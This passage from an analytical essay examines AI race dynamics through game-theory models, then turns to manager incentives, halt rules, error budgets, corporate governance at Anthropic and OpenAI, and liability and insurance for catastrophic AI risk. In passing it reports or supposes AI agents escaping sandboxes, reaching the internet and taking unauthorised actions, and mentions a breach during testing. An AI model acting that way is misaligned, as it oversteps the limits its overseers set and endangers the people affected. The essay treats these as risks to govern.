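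The disagreement over which game AI companies are playing matters for the same reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it treats as the central assumption of the case for racing, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, also rejects that model and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. In the table, changing market share by five percentage points is enough to turn one game into the other, and nobody has measured the first-mover advantage in AI that precisely.

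Similar products make a race more likely. A firm gains from getting ahead of a rival only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, which is more likely when both firms build in the same way. If the two products' risks were unrelated, the 75% case would also become one of fear rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the test misses a quarter of unsafe products, the products have a 60% chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market. Each firm would prefer its rival to release first and reveal whether their shared design is safe. A firm that waits while its rival releases can expect to earn $180 million, while the rival can expect $20 million. So both wait and earn about $69 million each, although they would earn $100 million each if both released.

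Such waiting is a mistake only from the firms' point of view. If users gain as much from a safe product as its makers do, society should prefer to wait when an unsafe release would do more than about $2.4 billion of harm. Choi and colleagues find more generally that nobody should release early if the harm is large enough and the future counts about as much as the present.

They also find that when profits and losses are of equal size, firms tend to release too early if the chance that a product is unsafe is a little over 50%, but tend to wait at higher levels. Above about 73%, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

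### When pacing can hold

Unlike those models, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets a firm slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can see how far the other has got. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, $g$. A disaster that ends both firms' profits for good is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the level that safety research can handle.

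A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does, so when both race, each firm's profit grows at $\alpha - \beta$. Suppose that this joint growth is 0.04 a year, the discount rate $r$ is 0.10 and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms start at the safety boundary and pace along it forever, each firm is worth

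$$\frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)} = \frac{1}{0.10 - 0.5 \times 0.04} = 12.5$$

times its current annual profit. If both race, and disaster strikes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year (the hazard), each is worth

$$\frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda} = \frac{1}{0.06 + \lambda}$$

Pacing halves the speed of both firms, which lowers each firm's growth by two percentage points. It is worthwhile only if it removes a hazard of more than 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster a year.

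If racing carries less than a 2% chance of disaster each year, a race is the only possible outcome, in the sense that at least one firm would abandon any attempt to keep to a slower pace forever. This holds even if both firms accept that disaster is likely eventually. Two firms would still rather race at a 1% annual risk, which gives them about a 10% chance of destroying their industry within a decade.

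Above 2%, both firms prefer pacing, but a shared preference does not by itself produce it. An outcome lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its plan. When progress is visible, pacing is an equilibrium if both firms value it at least as much as a joint race, because each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks away. But racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate $\alpha$, since its rival is not slowing down with it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes

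$$(1 - g)\alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.06, the threshold is 5% a year. Between 2% and 5%, two firms that both want to pace can be stuck in a race because each expects the other to race. Above 5%, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

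In this example, an evaluation that triples both firms' estimate of the hazard, from 0.5% to 1.5%, has no effect on their speed. Doubling the estimate from 1.5% to 3% makes pacing possible but not certain, and doubling it again to 6% rules out continued racing. So a company may take a warning seriously and still not slow down, because the warning is too weak to change its best choice.

Firms also have to start pacing themselves before they get too far ahead of the safety boundary. If they are already ahead, pausing leaves them exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up. At a hazard of 3%, they prefer racing to pausing if catching up would take more than about 2.6 years. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth to keep pace with it. If the rate of safety research, $g$, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the hazard at which pacing becomes possible falls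 from 2% to 1%.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

In the model so far, each firm sees immediately when the other breaks away. But real companies use AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between when a firm reaches a level of capability and when its rival sees it.

A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival paces at half speed gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress. The rival then finds out and races too, but it can never catch up because neither firm can exceed full speed. The cheat keeps its lead, and the higher profits that come with it, until disaster strikes. The longer the delay, the more cheating pays. Their formula gives these limits for the example:

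| Hazard per year | Value of a joint race (pacing is worth 12.5) | Possible if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | Racing | None |
| 2.1% | 12.3 | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 3% | 11.1 | Racing or pacing | 4.8 years |
| 4% | 10.0 | Racing or pacing | 12.5 years |
| 6% | 8.3 | Pacing | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing. At a hazard of 2.1%, five months of secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile. At 3%, secrecy would have to last almost five years, and at 6%, cheating is never worthwhile. However, Fudenberg and Koh use a looser test of equilibrium for hidden progress, and under that test a joint race remains possible at every hazard.

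Secrecy could be more harmful in reality than in the economic model, which assumes that a hidden capability brings no profit or danger until the firm deploys it. A frontier developer can use an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research, which makes a secret lead grow, and the Hugging Face breach showed that an AI model can do harm during testing. If outside evaluators with employee-like access could report what they saw to rivals, the rivals would learn of hidden capabilities sooner.

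More visibility does not always help. In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster occurs. If it travels quickly, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When firms are also moderately unsure whether their rival would ever stop, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because firms lose less by waiting for confirmation and neither wants to go first, but still faster news solves this problem.

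Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In their model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, so a team that discovers a close rival can only cut corners on safety. Other work summarised in *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that firms also neglect safety when they overestimate a rival, while a firm that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Information about a rival is therefore most useful when it shows whether the rival is slowing down and leaves time to respond.

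### More than two firms

Although two firms are easier to coordinate than five, Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms stop before a certain danger point holds for any number of firms when every stop is visible immediately. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and will want to follow. Fudenberg and Koh have not extended the result on hidden capabilities to any number of firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between several laboratories that choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. He assumes, for illustration, that three laboratories racing for 18 months have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A month's delay lowers that risk, and a laboratory accepts the delay only if the fall is at least

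$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.0025 + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.083$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's value. The fall is in cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together. If the laboratories decided jointly, they would accept the delay for a fall of only 0.0025, which is 33 times smaller. A warning that called for a delay worth 0.03 would therefore persuade the industry as a whole to wait but none of its members.

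With two laboratories the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%. For these figures, Gan holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given speed. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, up to five laboratories. Together with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, this suggests that the link between more competitors and more danger is fairly robust across models, though neither result is evidence from a real market.

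Gan also estimates how much one careful laboratory can achieve alone. If it almost stops its capability research, its two rivals partly slow theirs, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6%. Acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would, but the careful laboratory gives up most of its chance of winning.

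Competition also offsets some of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories didn't change speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. In Gan's model the laboratories respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. This fits with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress helps pacing, because firms in their model can reward each other's restraint, while those in Gan's cannot.

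The size of these effects depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, a laboratory demands only about seven times as much from a delay as the industry would. Below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the speed of racing that Gan assumes.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He calls this an ideal, since some research would stay private and foreign rivals would read the rest. The model also leaves out people who would misuse published capabilities.

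### Does greater danger bring restraint?

The models disagree most about severe risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard rules out a continued race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) rejects the idea that a large enough shared catastrophe will make firms hold back. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms also race for a prize with negative value.

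The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when one firm holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safe until its rival catches up, and the rival may then pause as well. In the other models, somebody builds the dangerous system anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better fits a frontier developer with a clear lead. The leading American developers have nearly equal AI models, so their situation is closer to the other assumption, and the hopeful result is less likely to apply to them.

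The model also assumes that firms care only about profit, and relaxing that assumption can make restraint much more attractive. In the worked example, firms race at a hazard of 1% because racing is worth 14.3 years of current profit and pacing 12.5. If a firm also counted the harm a disaster would do to other people, it would prefer pacing once it put that harm at more than about 20 years of profit. For a company earning $10 billion a year, that is $200 billion, or 20,000 deaths at $10 million each. Any company that gave even modest weight to strangers' lives would pass that threshold when considering a catastrophe with millions of victims.

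Concern for others can also make a race worse when it becomes the fear of less responsible rivals that some Anthropic staff have described. A firm that thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster has high enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's sense, and will take more risk to win even if its motives are good.

The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the risk. Suppose one firm in the worked example thinks the hazard is 3% and the other thinks it is 1%. The second firm races. The first would have liked to pace, but because its rival is certain to race, it would slow down alone only if it thought the hazard was above 5%, so it races too. The lower estimate therefore determines how fast both firms go. However convincing a worrying evaluation is, it cannot change this if only the company that ran it sees the results. That company might slow the race more by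 letting its rival repeat the test.

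## Managers' incentives and how to change them

A launch depends on managers whose pay and careers may reward speed even when their company would gain by waiting. A board that wants caution can therefore still get rushed launches if it pays managers for speed. The racing models leave this out because they treat each company as a single decision-maker.

### Why a bonus for speed costs care

Economists used to model a worker as having one task, which she does more of if the reward is larger. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks that compete for her attention. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, expect teachers to teach the tested skills at the expense of curiosity and clear writing. One teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to improve her own rating.

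Suppose a manager divides her effort between speed and care, and only the total tires her. The company pays her $\alpha_s$ for each extra unit of speed and $\alpha_c$ for each extra unit of care. She works on both only if

$$\alpha_s = \alpha_c$$

because otherwise she gains by moving effort to the better-paid task. If nobody can measure care, $\alpha_c$ is zero, and in this simple version even a small bonus for speed draws all her effort away from care. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus, provided she will do some of both without extra pay.

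The company could reward care using a rough measure, such as the number of faults that users find after launch. But her pay would then depend partly on luck, and people want compensation for that. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the compensation comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha_c^2\, \sigma^2$$

where $r$ is how much she dislikes risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the reward quadruples this cost, so a poor measure of care can support only a weak reward for it. The reward for speed then has to be weak as well.

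AI development has the same imbalance, because launch dates are visible and the accidents that careful testing prevented can't be counted. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer demand and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches is part of staying at the frontier, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*. It did not tell them how much it spends on safety. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Even that figure doesn't measure how careful the company is, since a team can use a lot of computing power on tests that would never stop a launch.

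Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for a flat salary. A safety team without launch bonuses fits this advice. But the team needs some power over the launch, or the people who do get bonuses can ignore it.

### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries including cars, chemicals and semiconductors, to describe how pressure for output crowds out prevention. When a team falls behind its target, managers press people to work harder. One project manager whose part of a product was late had to phone his boss every hour until it was ready. Once people cannot work longer hours, they find time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation.

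When people skip maintenance, output rises at once, but the damage takes months or years to appear. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period". Managers conclude from the early results that the shortcut worked, and they may have moved to another job before the damage appears. When the neglected machines start to fail, output drops, the pressure increases and people skip even more maintenance.

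Repenning and Sterman built their model from these cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it. But simple arithmetic is enough to show why it is hard to credit managers for preventing accidents. If 50 managers each delay a launch that has a 2% chance of causing an accident, they will prevent about one accident between them. Nobody will know which manager prevented it, but all 50 delays will appear in the accounts as costs.

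### A $200,000 bonus and a $500 million accident

Suppose a manager gets a $200,000 bonus for launching on time, and the launch has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm. A delay would remove the risk, but the manager would lose the bonus. The expected harm is $10 million, 50 times the bonus, yet the manager earns more by launching.

The company then adds a rule that it will reclaim the bonus after an accident. This costs the manager

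$$0.02 \times \$200{,}000 = \$4{,}000$$

in expectation, so launching is still worth $196,000 to her. For delay to pay, her personal loss after an accident, $F$, would have to satisfy

$$F > \frac{B}{\Delta p} = \frac{\$200{,}000}{0.02} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

where $B$ is the bonus and $\Delta p$ is the fall in the probability of an accident. Few managers could pay that much. If the delay only halved the risk, the penalty would have to be $20 million, and if the original risk were one in a thousand, it would have to be $200 million even for a delay that removed it completely. Personal penalties are therefore weakest against rare catastrophes, which are the accidents that safety frameworks mostly try to prevent.

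It is much cheaper to stop punishing the delay. If the manager keeps her bonus when she postpones a launch for a good safety reason, she no longer loses $200,000 by waiting, and the $4,000 threat is enough to give her a reason to wait. She might then cite safety as the reason for a project that was late anyway, so someone else should confirm it.

Managers also care about their reputations and about other people. If a manager expected an accident to cost her $3 million in future earnings, a 2% chance of one would be an expected loss of $60,000. She would still launch if she thought only of money, but she might well wait if she cared about the victims.

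### Deferred pay and safety targets

Banks have the most experience with reclaimable pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years and keep the right to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. In 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo took back $75 million from two former executives, after staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. The Wells Fargo case shows that boards can reclaim pay after a public scandal, but not that the threat of losing pay changes managers' decisions beforehand.

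Executives can get round rules that reclaim bonuses by negotiating a higher salary instead. If the company must prove that a manager ignored a warning before it can reclaim her pay, she has a reason to keep warnings out of writing. A better rule would reclaim pay from everyone who approved a harmful launch, whether or not there is a record that they were warned, although careful managers would then sometimes lose money through bad luck.

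Shares that executives receive over several years also work as deferred pay, because an accident can lower their value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that new share awards to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on its stock market listing. Neither condition concerns safety. Still, these awards encourage growth less than Elon Musk's SpaceX awards, which depend on the company's market value and on goals such as a colony on Mars, as Gerut (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*.

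Some companies base part of executives' bonuses on safety. In 2024, after hackers stole American officials' emails from its systems, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. But it is hard to choose what to measure. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, because its overall incident figures were good. An AI company could make the same mistake if it based bonuses on how many harmful answers its filters blocked and ignored that its agents were breaking out of their sandboxes.

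### When a safety bonus hides the injuries

A target can also discourage people from reporting what goes wrong. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares bonuses for low injury rates with bonuses for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), about 22% of American manufacturers paid for low rates and 14% for behaviour. Only 25% had any such scheme, so at least 11% paid for both.

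When a bonus depends on low injury rates, a worker who reports an injury may cost himself and his colleagues money. Some of the 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought such schemes might discourage reporting, for example when an injury is fairly minor (Insurance Journal, 2012). GAO found little research on this, so the evidence is mostly informed opinion. But the incentive is clear, and it makes falling injury figures hard to interpret, because a factory that halves its reported injuries may have become safer or its workers may have stopped reporting half of them.

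The alternative is to reward people for reporting near misses. *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (Business Insurance, 2012) contrasts this approach with that of a refinery that tied bonuses to low injury rates. If a company pays for each report, staff may send in dozens of trivial ones, so it should probably reward reports that lead to a fix.

Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting them rather than paying them. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, which limits its use as a way to escape punishment. The system has collected more than two million reports, but nobody can say how many accidents it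 prevented. It works partly because NASA does not employ the pilots. An AI company's own hotline lacks that separation, and staff who have seen a colleague lose her job after objecting may not trust it.

Protected reporting conflicts with targets for low incident numbers. If reporting becomes safer, people should report more incidents, and a manager whose bonus depends on low numbers would lose money even though the company was learning more.

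### Vetoes for safety staff

A launch veto gives a safety officer the power to stop a release without persuading the people who want it. At most companies, safety staff can only recommend, as the engineers at Morton Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. OpenAI went somewhat further in September 2024, when it gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns.

The closest evidence comes from banks, whose risk officers try to restrain profitable lending and trading. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that American banks with stronger, more independent risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This may be because cautious banks hire stronger risk officers, and few of these officers had a true veto. Still, a bank whose risk officer is among its best-paid executives is plainly different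 from one whose risk officer reports to the head of trading.

Managers can weaken a veto without abolishing it. They can appoint someone agreeable to hold it, show the veto holder the model only two days before launch, or call a new model an update that needs no approval.

A veto can also cause too much delay. If a safety officer loses her job when a model she approved causes harm, and gets nothing when a launch goes well, she has an incentive to block any model with even a tiny risk. One remedy is to let her veto lapse after two weeks unless the board extends it, and to require the board to explain in writing if it lets the veto lapse. This would give her time to run another test and keep the board responsible for weighing the benefits.

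### Halt rules

A pre-set halt rule specifies, before anyone sees the evaluation results, which result will stop the work. This helps with the problem of credit, because a manager who follows it does not have to defend the delay as her own choice.

Medical trials have used such rules for decades, often with an independent committee that sees the results before the drug's maker does. In December 2006, the committee monitoring the trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen less than 1% of the time. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, but abandoned it within a day.

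That example shows restraint, but Pfizer could hardly have won approval for a drug that seemed to kill people. The committee could also base its decision on a count of deaths. An AI company's rule is easier to evade if it depends on a phrase like "meaningful help", because staff can argue about whether the result qualifies. The company can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did, or miss its deadline, as OpenAI did when an agent reached the internet in September 2026.

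Halt rules cause false alarms too. If a weekly check has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the work, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%$$

Managers will soon press for a looser rule if every alarm halts deployment for a month. They are more likely to tolerate a halt of a few hours, which gives staff time to find out whether the alarm is real. A company can therefore use a sensitive trigger for a short halt and require stronger evidence for a long one.

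### Error budgets

Google's engineers developed error budgets to settle a similar argument between staff who wanted to release new features and staff who had to keep services running. Both groups agree in advance how much failure is acceptable. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of a 30-day month:

$$0.001 \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 \approx 43 \text{ minutes}$$

Developers can release what they like while some of those minutes remain. Once the minutes run out, releases stop, apart from urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target. This gives developers who want to release often their own reason to be careful, because a sloppy release may use up the minutes and block later ones.

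Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* popularised error budgets, and many online services have adopted them. Most of the evidence comes from engineers describing their own practice, not from comparisons with similar teams that lacked a budget. Teams that try to get around the limit usually define failure narrowly, blame an outage on someone else, or ask for a larger budget after using up the first one.

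An AI company could apply the same method to agents that exceed their instructions. Suppose it allows 20 serious unauthorised actions per million sessions, and a model runs 500,000 sessions a month, which gives a monthly budget of ten. If the model takes eight such actions in the first week, the team has a strong reason to fix it before adding new abilities. Automatic monitoring should do most of the counting, because a team that counts its own failures is tempted to under-report them, like the workers with injury bonuses.

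Error budgets work for frequent, minor failures but are nearly useless for catastrophes. If each launch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a company has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 launches without one, with its budget untouched. No one would want a budget that allows even one catastrophe a year, either. The budget would have to count near misses instead, so that a model's escape from a sandbox uses it up even if the escape causes no harm.

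Paying the bonus despite a justified delay seems the best of these designs to start with, because it is cheap and removes most of the conflict in the example. A short veto and independent counting of incidents would then protect against managers who still prefer speed. None of these measures works if the board wants the launch, and the board's freedom to wait depends partly on the company's owners.

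### What public-benefit status allows

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that Anthropic's directors have legal protection if they consider all three and make informed decisions in which they have no personal interest.

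This permits a delay but does not require one. A board that weighed the dangers and launched anyway would have the same protection as a board that waited. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but the law does not require an independent audit. Only shareholders can sue the board for neglecting that purpose, and they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so in practice shareholders would rely on the $2 million threshold.

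OpenAI's charter has stricter wording. It requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. Directors must still decide whether launching or waiting serves the mission, and a director who thinks OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals can choose in good faith to launch.

A company's legal form probably matters less for a short delay than it seems, because directors of an ordinary company can also postpone a product to avoid an accident that would later hurt shareholders. It matters more when waiting would permanently cost shareholders money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation does not have to take the highest reasonable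 price when it is for sale. There are few other rulings, so boards cannot be sure how far this freedom goes.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic adds a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust has a special share that lets it elect directors. News reports often say that it elects a majority of the board, but the details in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* make its control look weaker:

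| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

If the trustees wanted to delay a launch that the founders supported, their three directors would need the vote of the seventh director, whom the trust could not remove without the committee's consent. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Replacing directors could easily take longer than the few weeks in which a launch decision is still open.

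Outside investors have even less power to speed up a launch that the founders want to delay. Their shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders keep control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The structure therefore protects caution much better when the founders want it than when only the trustees do.

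KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both will have seen regulators or governments stop things before, but the other five directors can outvote them.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it a daily share price without giving the new shareholders control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors would therefore find it hard to claim that a costly delay surprised them.

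The board can still face financial pressure in other ways. Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, whether it uses them or not. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be nearly $1 billion a week, more than its average weekly revenue in the first half of 2026, so its revenue has to keep growing. If one model were delayed by six weeks, existing models would still use the computers and earn money, but a long halt might leave the company unable to pay its bills. Many customers can also leave at any time, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

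Investors may sometimes want more caution. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether Anthropic can grow. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay, which is consistent with investors wanting more caution. Gadinis expects a listed company to face more questions and give more answers, which would help outsiders see whether it keeps its promises.

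Staff shares are a less obvious source of pressure. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its directors had no duty to increase profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares. That dispute was not about holding back a particular model, and many employees may have supported Altman for reasons other than their shares. But a board with the legal right to act can still give way if staff threaten to leave, and Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat.

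The founders have the strongest position at Anthropic, and their own stakes make them more careful than the manager with the bonus, though only up to a point. Gerut puts each founder's share at 1.4–1.5% of the company, worth $21–30 billion at the valuations then under discussion. Take a founder with 1.4% and the same 2% chance of a $500 million accident. If Anthropic had to pay for all the harm, the launch would cost her

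$$0.014 \times 0.02 \times \$500 \text{ million} = \$140{,}000$$

in expectation. If a delay would cost the company $5 million in profit, her share of that is $70,000, so she should wait. But if the company had to pay for only a fifth of the harm, her expected loss from launching would fall to $28,000, and on money alone she should launch. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, which weakens the personal motive in both directions. It does not change the comparison, because the charities would gain and lose in the same proportions.

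## Liability, insurance and legal penalties

The law can require developers to compensate people injured by their models, so that companies pay for more of the harm they risk causing. Shareholders then have a reason to take worrying evaluation results seriously.

Victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are hard to prove with AI. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means when training a frontier model, so a court may decide that a developer was careful because it did what its rivals did. Causation is hard to prove because, for example, a hospital that loses its computers in a cyberattack may never find out whose model the attackers used.

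### A company can lose only what it owns

Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a company with $100 billion in assets goes bankrupt long before it has paid for everything, so the most it can expect to lose is

$$0.01 \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$1 \text{ billion}$$

Liability gives a company too little reason to delay a risky deployment if the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose it expects to lose $1 billion by deploying now, while the expected harm to society is more than $3 billion. If a delay would remove the risk at a cost of $3 billion, society should want the delay, but the company would be financially better off refusing it. Even if the possible harm were ten times as large, the company would still expect to lose only $1 billion, because it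 cannot pay more than it has. Liability therefore works best for moderate accidents and worst for catastrophes, including extinction, after which no one could sue.

Even a very valuable company may be unable to compensate the victims of a very large accident. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares, but an accident that caused damage on that scale would destroy much of this value before any victim was paid.

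### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts extend it to training and deploying advanced AI. Victims would no longer have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which is hard when nobody knows how to make a model safe.

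A revised European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. They still have to prove that the system was defective.

Strict liability can also cause too much delay, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but would not receive all the benefit. In the earlier example of a month's delay, launching would be better for society if users would lose $100 million by waiting, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would still wait.

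Even under strict liability, a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish malice or recklessness. He would add them whenever a company has an accident it can pay for that shows it was also risking one it couldn't.

In the example, $900 billion of the possible harm is beyond the company's means, which at a 1% chance is $9 billion of expected harm that it can ignore. Suppose the same fault also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident with $200 million of damage. To make the company count the missing $9 billion, a court would have to add

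$$\frac{\$9 \text{ billion}}{0.10} = \$90 \text{ billion}$$

to the bill for the smaller accident. The company could just about pay it.

But an award of $90 billion would be 450 times the damage, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the award would be $1.8 billion, which adds only $180 million to what the company expects to lose. Weil's rule also depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If this accident had a 5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the company owns. If a model behaved well until the catastrophe, the courts would have no earlier accident to punish. Even when a suitable accident occurs, like the Hugging Face breach, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen.

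### Insurance, bonds and taxes

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. If a deployment had a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion in damage, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, and safeguards that halved the risk would save the company $5 billion. The insurer would want to inspect those safeguards, since it would have to pay if they failed. If it charged every company the same without inspecting safeguards, insurance would make things worse, because a company that had already paid its premium would gain nothing by being careful.

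No insurer could sell such a policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024, and that capital must also cover other risks, such as hurricanes. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims even from ordinary business policies. If the company could buy $50 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, it would bear $1.5 billion rather than $1 billion of the $10 billion.

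The American nuclear industry has a workable liability scheme. Operators buy about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. If damages exceed the pool, Congress decides who pays, so even this scheme leaves the public exposed to the cost of the worst accidents.

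A bond is money that a company deposits before release and gets back if nothing goes wrong for an agreed period. It protects victims if the company has spent its other money by the time they sue. Some American states let large coal companies promise to clean up their mines without depositing anything, and three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond paid out of the same $100 billion does not increase the amount the company can lose, but it would deter more if a regulator could keep it after a near miss. A 10% chance of forfeiting a $20 billion bond is an expected loss of $2 billion. The threat of forfeiture would also give the company a strong incentive to hide the near miss.

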